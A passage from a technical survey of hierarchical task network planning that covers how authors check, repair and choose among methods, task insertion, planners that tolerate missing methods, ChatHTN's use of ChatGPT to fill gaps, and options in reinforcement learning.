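In *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, Olz, Wierzba and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand a hierarchy better when they can see the inferred preconditions and effects of its compound tasks. They recruited 200 people with programming skills through an online platform and divided them into two equal groups. After a short tutorial, the participants saw a hierarchy for a robot arm that draws the letters L and U by moving between nine positions, and had to say which positions the arm would have visited by the end. One group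 also saw the inferred preconditions and effects, while the other saw only the compound tasks' names.

The median participant made 6 mistakes with the extra information and 8 without it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.03), but not for any of the three questions alone. The groups found the exercise about equally difficult, and around two-thirds of the participants reported problems understanding or completing it.

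The study is weak support for such a tool. The first group could read the answers from the effects they were shown, and the median member still made six mistakes. The study also tested whether people could predict what a hierarchy does, which is easier than noticing that it does something its author did not intend. When Olz and colleagues discussed uses of inferred conditions in 2025, this was still the only study they cited for helping people write or understand hierarchies.

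The paper contains a small example of the problem. Its tutorial describes a holiday in Vancouver as travelling there and then sightseeing. In the diagram, the actions for travelling put the tourist in Vancouver and those for sightseeing make the tourist happy. The text mistakenly swaps these two effects. A program that compared the text with the methods would have found the mistake.

### Checking and repairing a hierarchy

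That kind of comparison is one check an author can run before anyone uses a hierarchy. Olz and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that their algorithms could verify and correct hand-written preconditions and effects. Bercher and colleagues mention two older tools, McCluskey and Kitchin's from 1998 and GIPO, that check hierarchical models for certain properties and report violations.

A program can also look for methods that never work. Olz and colleagues analyse a single method by creating an artificial task that has no other method. If no state allows any refinement of that task, the method is useless and probably contains a mistake. Planning software doesn't always report such faults to the author. The program that prepared the problems for the 2025 evaluation simply removes tasks and methods that cannot be broken down into primitive actions. This speeds up planning, but an author who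 forgot to write a method might never find out.

These checks compare one part of the model with another, so they miss any mistake that the author makes consistently. If the author believes that delivering a cup includes throwing it away afterwards, the declarations and the methods will match. The checks also miss the bus passenger who pays late, because paying late contradicts nothing in the model.

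An author can bring in outside information by writing test plans, some that the hierarchy should allow and some that it should not. A plan that should be allowed passes if the methods can produce it, and checking this is the plan verification problem from the previous section. One such test would show that the bus method wrongly excludes passengers who pay at the counter.

A passenger who pays late is harder to catch with test plans. The model has three actions for the bus trip, so paying the driver on boarding and paying just before arrival are both the same plan: board, buy, get out. Marking this plan as unwanted would also rule out paying promptly. Test plans can distinguish only between behaviours that the model represents differently. They also cover only the cases that someone thought to include, which is a small sample when a recursive hierarchy permits infinitely many plans.

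When a test fails, a program can look for a change to the methods that would make it pass. Lin and Bercher analysed the computational complexity of such changes in 2021. Even when a program finds a repair, there may be several that fit the same test. To allow the passenger who pays at the counter, it could do any of the following:

- delete the constraint that boarding comes before buying, which allows both orders;
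- reverse the constraint, so that passengers must buy before boarding;
- leave the old method alone and add a second one with the new order.

All three pass the test. If the program chooses the smallest change, it will probably delete the constraint, which still lets the late payer through. Reversing the constraint excludes the late payer but also everyone who pays the driver. The test does not identify which of these the author would want. Learning from examples has the same limitation. Ilghami and colleagues (cited in Olz et al., 2025) used training data from users to learn when a method applies. If a condition makes no difference in the examples, the program will not learn it.

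A better repair for the bus trip is to add a fourth action, riding, and require the passenger to board and buy a ticket before riding and get out afterwards. The hierarchy then permits exactly two plans, one with payment at the counter and one with payment to the driver at the start, so the late payer's trip is no longer a solution. But neither the checks nor the test plans would have suggested this change. Someone had to notice that it matters whether a passenger pays before or during the ride, and then add the ride to the model.

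## Who chooses among the permitted methods, and by what standard?

Even the repaired bus method permits two plans, and something has to decide which one the traveller follows. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003), on the successor to the planner SHOP, lists where such choices come from. Several methods may fit a task, several objects may satisfy a method's precondition, the subtasks may allow more than one order, and each subtask may have alternatives of its own. Each alternative is a branch in the planner's search, and a standard HTN does not rank the branches.

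To compare the ways of choosing, suppose the task of travelling to San Francisco has three methods, with invented prices and times.

| Method | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 40 dollars | 6 hours |
| Train | 90 dollars | 3 hours |
| Car | 10 dollars | 2 hours |

The car belongs to someone else, who has not given permission to use it. The author meant travellers to take the car only with the owner's permission, but forgot to make that a precondition. The hierarchy therefore permits a car trip that the author did not intend.

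### The first plan that works

The simplest way to choose is to try the methods in the order the file lists them. Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva (2022) describe a planner that does this in *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations*. HyperTensioN, which they entered in the 2020 planning competition, tries a task's methods one after another, backtracks when one fails, and returns the first plan that works. In hierarchical planning, they write, "preferences appear as the order in which such decisions are considered".

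If the file lists the bus first and the car last, the traveller takes the car only when neither the bus nor the train is possible. If someone moves the car to the top, every traveller takes it. Both files permit the same plans, so checking only which plans are permitted cannot reveal the difference.

In SHOP2, the order of alternatives can also change which ones are permitted, because an author may write them inside one method as an if-then-else. The planner must then use the first branch whose condition holds. Under the rule "if a bus runs today, go by bus; otherwise, go by train", the planner finds no plan on a day when the bus runs but is full. If the bus and the train were separate methods, it would go back and try the train.

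Other planners estimate which branch will lead to a plan soonest, and can sometimes rule out all but one. *A Look-Ahead Technique for Search-Based HTN Planning* (Olz and Bercher, 2023) proposes a procedure for totally ordered problems. It goes through the remaining tasks from left to right, keeping a set of all the facts that could be true at each point. At a compound task, it rules out every method that needs a fact outside the set. It then adds the facts that the remaining methods might make true, and removes only the facts that all of them are certain to make false.

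Suppose a traveller first spends an evening in Phoenix, at a restaurant or a concert, and then travels by bus or train. If the restaurant and the concert would each use up the money for the train, only the bus is left, and the planner can choose it before choosing between the restaurant and the concert. If no method is left, the planner abandons that branch. The procedure deliberately overestimates which facts could hold, so any method it rules out could never have worked, but a method it keeps may still fail. Olz and Bercher added the procedure to an existing planner, which then outperformed all others on the 2020 competition problems.

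A forced choice can still be a bad one. On a day without buses or trains, the same procedure would single out the car.

### The cheapest plan

SHOP2 can also choose by cost. Every action has a cost of 1 unless the author sets another value, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. An author who sets no values and asks for the lowest-cost plan therefore gets the one with the fewest actions, whether or not that was the aim.

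Nau and colleagues tried three ways of finding efficient plans. They wrote methods that led more or less directly to one, had the planner sort the alternatives at each choice by estimated efficiency, and let it keep searching after the first plan, dropping partial plans that could not beat the best so far. Sorting is quick but can favour choices that turn out worse later. In one competition domain, planes can fly or "zoom", which is faster but burns more fuel. Zooming seems to save time, but the plane may then have to stop and refuel.

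SHOP2 solved 899 of the 904 problems it attempted in the 2002 competition. The team never used the extended search in an official run. In trials, the search had hardly improved the plans, partly because the team had already put so much work into the methods. The quality of the plans came from the people who wrote the hierarchy. *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (2016) objects that this puts a heavy burden on those people and can lead to "brittle or error-prone domain models".

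In the travel example, minimising money selects the car, and so does minimising time. No compromise between the two helps. If an hour is worth *w* dollars to the traveller, the total costs are

bus: 40 + 6*w*  train: 90 + 3*w*  car: 10 + 2*w*

The bus is better than the train if the traveller values an hour at less than 50/3 dollars (about $16.67), and the train is better above that. The car is better than both for any value of an hour from zero upwards.

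Minimisation tends to pick out omissions like this one. Let *P* be the set of plans that the author meant to permit, and let *P′* be the larger set that results from leaving out a requirement. Since *P′* contains all of *P*,

min cost over *P′* ≤ min cost over *P*

If a method is missing a requirement, a planner that minimises cost will choose it whenever a plan that breaks the requirement has a lower cost than every acceptable plan. A planner that tries methods in the order they are written chooses the faulty method only if it comes early in the file or the others fail.

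### Preferences and advice

People often care about more than money and time. Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2009), in *HTN Planning with Preferences*, observe that HTNs describe a family of satisfactory plans but mostly provide no way to distinguish good ones from poor ones. They extended PDDL3, a standard planning language that can express preferences about states, so that users can also state preferences about tasks and methods. Their examples include never paying by MasterCard, going by rail when the destination is close, and arranging transport before accommodation. Each preference has a weight, and the planner searches for the plan whose violated preferences have the lowest total weight.

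A user's preferences could be written into the methods, but there are reasons to keep them separate. A user may want to pay for a rental car with a credit card that includes collision cover, and for a flight with one that earns points. A preference attached to the method for paying could not easily refer to the larger task of booking the car or the flight. Keeping preferences separate also lets many users share one set of methods.

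The planner HTNPlan-P returns a series of plans, each better than the last. On 71 of 81 problems from three domains, the stronger of its two versions found a plan at least as good as every rival's. The last plan improved on the first by an average of 40 per cent for planetary rovers, 72 per cent for trucks and 8 per cent for travel. So a planner that stops at the first executable plan can miss much better ones, even when preferences have guided its search.

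A user can also give instructions for a single problem. *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (Myers, 1996) proposes a framework in which such advice constrains both the finished plan and the choices made while refining it. Advice may concern the method, such as going by train, or who or what fills a role, such as which company runs the service. The algorithm returns only plans that satisfy the advice, so conflicting advice can leave no plan at all. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) therefore introduces *soft enforcement*, in which the planner follows advice where it can but drops any that causes a conflict. This suits preferences, such as a request for a window seat, better than prohibitions, such as a ban on taking other people's cars.

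Li and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, infer the standard from a user's behaviour. Their program learns task networks that generate plans in roughly the proportions the user prefers. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose among methods according to the reward they bring.

### Some refinement or every refinement

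A planner can save a great deal of work by postponing these choices, provided it knows that a good one will be available later. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe worked out in 2007 when it can know this, and Wolfe, in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, developed the idea further. They call a compound task a high-level action. Its *reachable set* from a state *s*, written Reach(*s*, *h*), is the same set of possible end states as R_s(*c*) in the previous section. For two tasks in a row,

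Reach(*s*, [*h*₁, *h*₂]) = ⋃ Reach(*s*′, *h*₂) over all *s*′ in Reach(*s*, *h*₁)

A high-level plan works if its reachable set contains at least one goal state. This semantics is called *angelic* because the planner can later choose a refinement that succeeds. If an opponent chose the refinement, every state in the set would have to satisfy the goal.

Exact reachable sets are expensive to compute, so the planner uses a lower approximation, Reach⁻, which contains only states that are certainly reachable, and an upper one, Reach⁺, which leaves out only states that certainly are not:

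- If Reach⁻ contains a goal state, some refinement works, and the planner can commit to the plan.
- If Reach⁺ contains no goal state, no refinement works, and the planner can discard the plan.
- Otherwise, it breaks down one of the tasks and tests the results.

After committing, the planner picks a goal state in Reach⁻ and works backwards. It finds a state from which the last task can reach that goal state, then makes that state the target for the task before. Repeating this step turns each task into a separate, smaller problem. If the plan is to travel to San Francisco and then visit a museum, the planner can establish that the plan works before checking any timetables.

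The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the approximations. Olz and Bercher point out that Marthi, Russell and Wolfe take these as input without explaining how to infer or verify them. The 2007 version also departs from standard HTN planning, because an action whose preconditions fail is dropped from the plan instead of making the plan invalid.

Once actions have costs, the planner can also discard plans that work. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) gives two conditions under which it never discards the best one. Every primitive plan that belongs to a high-level action must also belong to one of that action's refinements, and the upper and lower bounds on cost must be correct. The planner can then drop a high-level plan if its lower bound is above the upper bound of another plan that leads to the same states. Vega-Brown and Roy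 used such abstractions to find near-optimal robot motions in problems with 10¹³ states.

Both results hold for the car. If there are no buses or trains, San Francisco is still in the reachable set of travelling, but only because of the faulty method. If the planner's bounds show that the car costs at most 15 dollars and the bus at least 35, and the goal is just to arrive, it can drop the bus without working out any of its steps. The first of Vega-Brown and Roy's conditions also ensures that refinement does not lose the car trip.

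The angelic guarantee and the author's requirement differ in a quantifier. For a task *c* in state *s*,

planner: *some* executable refinement of *c* from *s* reaches the goal

author: *every* executable refinement of *c* from *s* is in the intended set

Neither implies the other. In the example, the first is true and the second is false. If the only method were to wait at a stop where no bus ever came, every refinement might be acceptable and none would reach San Francisco.

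An author who leaves a choice open without knowing how the planner will make it needs every permitted refinement to be acceptable. If the author knows that the planner minimises the money spent, only the cheapest refinement has to be acceptable. But which refinement is cheapest depends on the state. Buses fill up and trains stop running, so a method that is rarely the cheapest may still be the cheapest on some days. The weaker requirement therefore helps most when the author can foresee the states in which the hierarchy might be used.

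Programmers have met the same difficulty. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2010) describes programs with an operator that picks whatever value will let the computation finish. Many runs may succeed through this foresight without following any sensible algorithm, and the programmer has to add assertions to exclude them.

### Sound abstraction

A high-level description can at least be made to agree with the detailed model. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) relates two models of the same agent in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A mapping turns each high-level action into a low-level program, which may leave choices open, and each high-level fact into a low-level condition. In the paper's example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level action of delivering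 becomes unloading and then getting a signature. The high-level fact that a shipment has priority becomes the condition that it is express or the weather is bad. Priority shipments may not use route B.

The high-level model is a *sound abstraction* if, whenever it entails that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some condition, the low-level model entails that some executable refinement of the sequence achieves the translated condition. A *complete abstraction* satisfies the converse. The high-level model in the example does not specify whether the shipment has priority, so it does not entail that route B is possible. It does entail that the agent can take routes A and C and then deliver, so soundness guarantees that suitable roads exist.

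Banihashemi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for checking soundness and completeness. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) computes the high-level model from the low-level one for a restricted class of mappings. Nobody has to describe the high-level actions by hand, which removes one source of error. But if anyone can take the car in the low-level model, anyone can also take it in a sound abstraction of that model.

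Soundness is again a guarantee about some refinement, but when the environment is unpredictable, a guarantee can also cover every way it might react. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) separates the agent's choices, called angelic, from the environment's reactions, called devilish. A *weak plan* succeeds if the environment cooperates, while a *strong plan* succeeds however it reacts. In the paper's example, a driver may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road, and only some places have a spare. The short route passes through a place without one, so it is only a weak plan. A longer route stops at three places with spares before the destination, and is a strong plan.

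They prove that a strong high-level plan has a strong refinement if the agent can always complete the high-level actions at the low level. The refinement must work for every reaction of the environment, but the agent needs only one good strategy. An author who cannot control which method a planner picks is like the driver who cannot control the tyre. The safe course is to write only methods that would be acceptable if the planner picked them.

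### Repairing the car method

The most direct repair is to make the owner's permission a precondition of driving the car. As with the open loading bay, the precondition belongs on the action, so that it also covers any other method that uses the same car. Nobody can then take the car until someone has recorded the owner's consent. Without that consent, a planner that minimises money selects the bus, and one that minimises time selects the train.

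The author may also want to let the traveller ask for permission. If asking is modelled as an ordinary action whose effect is permission, the owner always agrees, and the optimal plan may be to ask and then drive. The owner's answer has to be modelled as a reaction of the environment, so that a strong plan must include something to do after a refusal, such as catching the bus.

A weighted preference is a weaker repair. Suppose driving without permission adds a penalty of 50 dollars. The car then costs 60 dollars, and a planner that minimises money chooses the bus. If the bus is full, the same planner chooses the car, because the train costs 90. When time counts as well, and both the bus and the train are available, the penalty has to exceed the smaller of

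30 + 4*w*  and  80 + *w*

Both grow with *w*, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every traveller. If the car is the only way to travel, no finite penalty prevents the planner from choosing it. PDDL3 also allows hard constraints on a whole plan, such as a rule that the agent never holds an explosive. A hard constraint against driving without permission would work as well as the precondition.

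All these repairs depend on the author noticing the omission and on someone keeping the record of permission up to date. They are also enough only if nothing else is missing. Once the car is excluded, the planner moves on to the next cheapest plan, which may also have a fault. An author can look for omissions by asking for the cheapest, fastest and shortest plans and reading those first, since a plan that skips a requirement will often be among them. This would probably expose the plan that uses the car, but not the one in which the passenger pays just before San Francisco, because that plan costs 40 dollars and takes six hours, like any other trip on the bus.

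## What happens when the hierarchy covers only part of the domain?

In the car example, the author left out a precondition. Authors also leave out whole methods, such as one for hitchhiking, and a standard HTN planner may then find no plan. Critics of HTN planning in the 1990s objected that it left agents unable to respond to situations the author had not anticipated.

A planner can get round gaps in the hierarchy by using actions that no method calls for, but it may then produce plans that the author wrote the methods to exclude. Researchers have proposed several ways to give planners some of this freedom, which differ in which of the author's requirements they preserve.

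### Declaring what the methods cover

Kambhampati and colleagues considered domains where experts have written methods for only some parts of a job. They want a planner to respect *user intent*, meaning that a plan must achieve the top-level goals and must also parse, so that the methods for those goals account for its steps. A partly covered domain lacks schema completeness by definition, so the planner needs a way to determine which gaps it may fill.

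Their planner starts from a goal and works backwards, adding steps to achieve any conditions the plan still lacks. In the travel domain, the traveller can reach San Francisco through three compound actions (travelling, going by bus and going by train) or three primitive ones (getting out of the bus, getting out of the train and hitchhiking). Suppose the planner may use any primitive action and picks getting out of the bus. The traveller must be on the bus to do this, so the planner adds getting in. The plan is now complete, but it doesn't include buying a ticket because neither step requires one.

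To prevent this, Kambhampati and colleagues require the planner to use the most abstract action available. One action *dominates* another if the first can be broken down into steps that include the second. Travelling dominates going by bus, which dominates getting out of the bus. When the planner adds a step to achieve a condition, it may not choose an action that is dominated by another action achieving the same condition. To reach San Francisco, it therefore has to add travelling, and the methods for travelling then bring in the ticket.

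Hitchhiking passes this test because no method contains it. If the author left it out on purpose, they can exclude it by declaring *hierarchicalized(c)*, which means that the methods cover every desirable way of achieving condition *c*. If the author declares this for being at a destination, the planner can't hitchhike. Otherwise it may, though it should try the compound tasks first.

Using the most abstract action can also produce absurd plans. Suppose a collector only wants to own a train ticket. Buying a ticket achieves this, but so does going by train, which dominates buying a ticket, so the collector would have to take a train journey to get one. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore let the domain author mark some effects of a compound task as *primary*, and the planner may use the task only to achieve those. If arriving is the only primary effect of going by train, the collector just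 buys a ticket. They acknowledge that they "punt" the problem by assuming that the domain author has chosen the primary effects carefully.

Whether these safeguards apply depends on the goal. If a traveller wants to be on the bus, perhaps to get out of the rain, no compound task has this as a primary effect. The most abstract action available is getting in, so the planner lets the traveller board without paying. The ticket requirement is part of the task of getting somewhere, so it doesn't apply to someone who only wants to be on the bus.

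Kambhampati and colleagues reply to the critics that whoever writes the hierarchy can begin with a few methods and declare more conditions covered as it grows. That person must still decide when to declare each condition covered. Doing so too early brings back the inflexibility, while waiting too long lets in unwanted plans.

### Adding actions to a decomposition

*Task insertion* keeps the task at the top of the hierarchy and lets the planner add primitive actions around those that the methods produce. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a company shipping a package from a warehouse in city A to a shop in city B. The package goes by truck to the airport, by plane to city B and by truck to the shop. Each leg consists of loading, moving and unloading, so the plan has nine actions. If the plane is not in city A, nobody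 can load the package onto it, and a standard planner fails. A planner with task insertion adds a tenth action, flying the plane to city A before loading.

Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, define the solutions. The planner applies methods until only primitive actions are left, then inserts any further actions and ordering constraints it likes. The result must have an executable linearisation. This changes the permitted set to

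permitted set with insertion = executable sequences that contain a sequence the methods generate

where "contain" means that the generated actions appear in the right order, possibly with others in between. Every plan that the hierarchy permitted before is still in the set. But adding actions to a permitted plan now always gives another permitted plan, as long as the agent can execute it. As Geier and Bercher put it, HTN planning specifies what must not be in a plan, whereas planning with insertion specifies what has to be in it.

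Insertion therefore removes the limits that made hierarchies more expressive than goals. A machine that should sound its horn exactly three times may sound it ten times. The workshop hierarchy required a worker to return as many tools as they took. With insertion, it requires only that they take at least one tool and later return at least one, so a worker who takes two and returns one still satisfies it.

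Even with insertion, a plan must include the steps its methods require. A traveller whose task is to go to San Francisco still has to buy a ticket, because both methods, going by bus and going by train, include the purchase. Insertion can fill gaps within these methods but can't replace a missing one, so the traveller can't hitchhike instead, even on a day when no buses or trains are running.

Insertion can fill those gaps badly, though. Suppose the traveller has no money, and the model includes an action for taking cash from a colleague's desk. The planner finds no plan without insertion, but with it the planner can have the traveller steal the fare and then buy a ticket, as the method requires.

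### Why insertion makes planning decidable

Geier and Bercher proved that insertion makes plan existence decidable, even for hierarchies with recursion and parallel tasks. Suppose a compound task appears among its own descendants in a decomposition. We can cut out everything between the upper occurrence and the lower one, and put the lower one's subtasks directly under the upper one. Any actions lost in the cut can go back in by insertion. The planner therefore never needs recursion, and no branch of the decomposition has to be longer than the number of compound tasks, |C|. If the largest method has *b* subtasks, decomposition produces at most *b*^|C| actions. Between two of these, the planner never needs to visit the same state twice, and |V| facts give 2^|V| states. So if there is any solution, there is one with at most

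*b*^|C| × (2^|V| + 1)

actions. With three compound tasks, methods of at most three steps and ten facts, the limit is 27 × 1,025 = 27,675 actions. A program can check every candidate up to the limit, and if none works, no plan exists.

*Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2025) summarises earlier results showing that plan existence with insertion is PSPACE-complete for ground problems with totally ordered methods. This is as hard as classical planning and, as far as anyone knows, easier than the same problem without insertion. With insertion, a program can also determine whether some permitted plan ends in a given bad state, which is impossible for HTNs in general. However, the answer will be yes more often than it would be without insertion.

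### Limiting what the planner may insert

Pantůčková and Barták let the domain author list the actions that the planner may insert. In their example, the methods for delivering a package cover loading and unloading, and the list contains only driving. An author could use such a list to allow extra flights but not theft. Restricting insertion this way loses Geier and Bercher's general guarantee of decidability, because an empty list gives standard HTN planning, which is undecidable in general.

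Their planner handles totally ordered methods. It first generates a sequence of actions from the methods without checking preconditions, then has a classical planner fill the gaps with actions listed as insertable. They tried two versions on a domain with pizza recipes but no methods for fetching the ingredients. One version filled all the gaps together and often carried several ingredients at once. The other filled each gap as it came up and made a separate trip for each ingredient. Both versions' plans satisfied the same hierarchy and list, so the algorithm still determined much of the behaviour after the domain author had chosen the insertable actions.

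An author can also restrict the circumstances in which the planner acts. Xiao et al. (2017), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints*, added state constraints to planning with task insertion and proved that this does not make it harder, in the worst case, to decide whether a plan exists. Such a constraint could require travellers to own the money they pay with, but the author would have to anticipate theft to write it.

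### Turning inserted actions into methods

If a planner has to insert an action, a method may be missing a step. Xiao and colleagues use such insertions to repair hierarchies. A *completion profile* assigns each inserted action to a compound task in the decomposition, as a missing subtask. The profile must respect the order of the plan, but this often leaves several possibilities. In the shipping example, the extra flight could be the first step of the air leg or the last step of the truck journey to the airport just before it.

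To choose between them, Xiao and colleagues ask experts which methods are more likely to be incomplete, and group the methods accordingly. The program chooses the repair that changes fewer methods in the group the experts trust most. If two repairs tie, it compares the next group. If an expert trusts the truck method more than the air method, the program therefore adds the flight to the air method. The original methods stay in the hierarchy alongside the refined ones.

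Xiao and colleagues prove that if a problem can be solved with insertion but not with the methods alone, some completion profile yields refined methods that solve it without insertion. In tests on three planning domains, their approach did better on new problems than HTN-MAKER, an earlier program that learns methods from example plans and descriptions of what each task should achieve.

The experts' ranking concerns which method lacks a step, not whether the inserted step is acceptable. If the planner had stolen the fare, the program could add the theft to the method for going by bus. A standard HTN planner would then permit theft, which it had previously excluded. The refinements are safer as suggestions for an expert to review, and Xiao and colleagues describe the approach as a way to assist experts.

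### Methods as advice

GoDeL, a planner from 2013, can work without any methods. In *The GoDeL Planning System*, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues write methods for achieving goals, such as having a package at a certain address, and each method lists subgoals to reach on the way. But any executable sequence of actions that achieves the goals in the required order counts as a solution, whether or not it follows a method.

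GoDeL first tries the methods and actions relevant to the current goal. If these fail, it looks for *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every solution, and uses them as subgoals if it has methods for them. As a last resort, it chains actions together like a classical planner. It will find a plan if one exists, whatever methods it has.

In experiments on a transport domain, removing the method for deliveries between cities made almost no difference, because GoDeL recovered the missing subgoals from landmarks. When only the method for deliveries within a city was left, action chaining produced about two-thirds of each plan. The plans were nearly twice as long, and planning took nearly ten times as long.

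GoDeL copes well with incomplete methods, but its methods no longer specify which plans are correct. Shivashankar and colleagues call them "suggestions". A bus method that included a ticket as a subgoal might lead GoDeL to a paid trip first, but a trip to San Francisco without a ticket would still be a correct solution. Their earlier planner, GDP, used similar methods but required every plan to follow them, so it could fail on solvable problems when methods were missing.

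De Silva, Padgham and Sardina, in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems*, keep more of the author's structure. They work with belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose among a library of recipes while acting and can plan from scratch if no recipe works. They argue that an agent planning from scratch should produce a *hybrid plan*, whose steps may include compound tasks from the library. The agent can still refine these tasks with the author's recipes and switch to another recipe if one fails.

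In an example from De Silva and colleagues, a Mars rover must send soil results from two locations. It can do this with a plan of four compound steps, in which it goes to the first location, does the experiment, and then repeats both steps at the second. But each experiment ends by opening a connection to the lander, sending the results and closing the connection, so the rover closes the connection after the first experiment and has to reopen it during the second. De Silva and colleagues prefer a plan of eight steps that opens it once. They break up the compound tasks that cause the redundancy and leave the others whole, including those for navigating and for obtaining results. They prove that whenever the problem has a solution, there is a plan that avoids redundant steps while staying as abstract as possible.

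A step is redundant in their sense if the goal doesn't need it. They assume in a footnote that an open connection uses a negligible amount of battery power. If the author had the rover close the connection to save power, or to free the channel for another rover, the shorter plan would defeat that purpose by leaving the connection open. The test would also count buying the bus ticket as redundant if the goal is only to be in San Francisco, because no step of the trip depends on it.

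### Actions outside the hierarchy in other people's behaviour

Gaps in a hierarchy also cause problems when a program uses it to infer what someone else is doing. An earlier recogniser by Höller and colleagues looks for a task whose methods can account for every action it observes. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, tested it on a cook making spaghetti carbonara. When they added a stray action, putting milk in a second pot, the recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the stray action was instead putting spaghetti in a third pot, it found no explanation.

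Zhang and colleagues treat such actions as insertions and give each possible task *g* a probability in the light of the observations *o*:

P(*g* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Each stray action makes the observations less likely under a given task but doesn't rule the task out, so the cook who touches the milk is still probably making carbonara. These results assume a planner that supports insertion and always finds a plan if one exists. Zhang and colleagues had no such planner, so their test of stray actions shows how the older recogniser fails but doesn't measure how well their own would perform.

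A graded judgement suits this purpose better than acceptance or rejection, since people make mistakes such as picking up the wrong plate. But it measures only how well an action fits a task, so a harmless slip and a theft would both count as stray actions. Someone would need a separate standard to tell them apart.

### A language model that supplies missing decompositions

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) fills gaps in the hierarchy by asking a language model. It works like the planner SHOP until it runs out of methods for a task. It then sends ChatGPT the task, the task's declared preconditions and effects, the current state and the available primitive actions, and asks how to carry out the task. It prompts ChatGPT again to turn the answer into a list of primitive actions, then continues planning from there.

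ChatGPT's answers are often wrong, so ChatHTN checks them. After the steps for each compound task, it adds a *verifier task*, an action that changes nothing and has the compound task's declared effects as its preconditions. If those effects don't hold, the verifier can't run, and the planner rejects that attempt. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that they needed verifiers after hand-written methods too, because methods that had always worked together sometimes produced plans that did not accomplish the task when they were combined with ChatGPT's steps.

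ChatHTN is provably *sound*, meaning that any plan it returns is executable in the model and that each compound task's declared effects hold when its steps end. Checking these effects is a stronger test than the legality criteria for methods, because it uses the state the plan actually reaches. It would catch the delivery method that moves a cup to the table and then tidies it into the bin, since the verifier for delivering comes after the tidying. But if tidying were a separate task after delivery, the plan would pass, because the effects of delivery only have to hold when that task ends.

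Soundness also doesn't guarantee that ChatHTN will find a plan when one exists or that the plan will match the user's intent, and it places no limit on side effects. If the declared effect of travelling is being in San Francisco, the verifier would accept hitchhiking or riding the bus without a ticket if ChatGPT proposed it. For any task that goes to ChatGPT, the verifier accepts the same plans as a classical planner with the declared effects as its goal.

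The published algorithm also turns to ChatGPT when methods apply but none of them leads to a plan. It therefore treats a case the author excluded on purpose the same as one the author forgot. Kambhampati and colleagues' declaration would distinguish the two, but ChatHTN has no equivalent.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on one problem in each of three domains: package delivery, household chores, and search and rescue. With all the methods in place, it solved each problem without calling ChatGPT. When they made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, but no plan passed the verifiers. When they removed one method, or all the methods for one task, ChatHTN found a plan within the five attempts allowed. The hardest case was the top-level delivery task, where one test succeeded only on the fifth attempt.

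The fix from the borrowed-car example, putting a precondition on the action itself, works here too. If riding the bus requires a ticket, every passenger has to pay, whatever ChatGPT proposes. Preconditions also hold under task insertion and GoDeL, since both return only plans that the agent can execute. Requirements on the whole plan, such as returning every tool, are harder to enforce this way.

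*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes a later version of ChatHTN that turns each verified answer from ChatGPT into a new method. The program works backwards from the task's effects to find the facts that must hold at the start, then replaces particular names with variables. After ChatGPT has produced a plan to rescue Maria, the planner can rescue John without another call. In tests on ten random problems in each of two domains, learning methods reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, and the planner solved at least as many problems. The planner did badly when the top-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to generate the entire plan.

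The learned methods contain only primitive actions, so they can't be recursive. A method learned at a place with two survivors rescues exactly two, and the planner has to query ChatGPT again when it finds three. Xu and Muñoz-Avila guarantee that the learned methods are correct, but "correct" again means that they achieve the declared effects. If ChatGPT proposes a bus ride without a ticket, the program learns a method for ticketless travel, which the planner can reuse for other passengers and other cities.

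## What do options fix, and what do they leave to the reward?

In reinforcement learning, a hierarchy can limit the behaviours that the learner compares by reward, or only change how quickly the learner finds the best one. Options can do either, depending on what else the agent can choose.

### How an agent chooses among options

An option consists of a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping rule. When one option ends, a higher-level policy μ picks the next from those that can start in the current state.

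The underlying problem is a *Markov decision process*, in which every action takes one time step, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the agent chooses only among options and follows each to its end, its choices take varying amounts of time, and the problem becomes a *semi-Markov decision process*. Sutton and colleagues prove that this holds for any Markov decision process and any fixed set of options. The value of following μ from state *s* is then

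V^μ(*s*) = Σ_o μ(*s*, *o*) [ r(*s*, *o*) + Σ_s′ p(*s*, *o*, *s*′) V^μ(*s*′) ]

Here μ(*s*, *o*) is the probability of choosing option *o* in state *s*, and r(*s*, *o*) is the expected total reward the agent collects while the option runs, discounted back to its start. The term p(*s*, *o*, *s*′) reflects both where the option ends and how long it takes. It is the probability of ending in *s*′ after exactly *k* steps, multiplied by γ^k and summed over all *k*. The last term is the value of continuing from *s*′.

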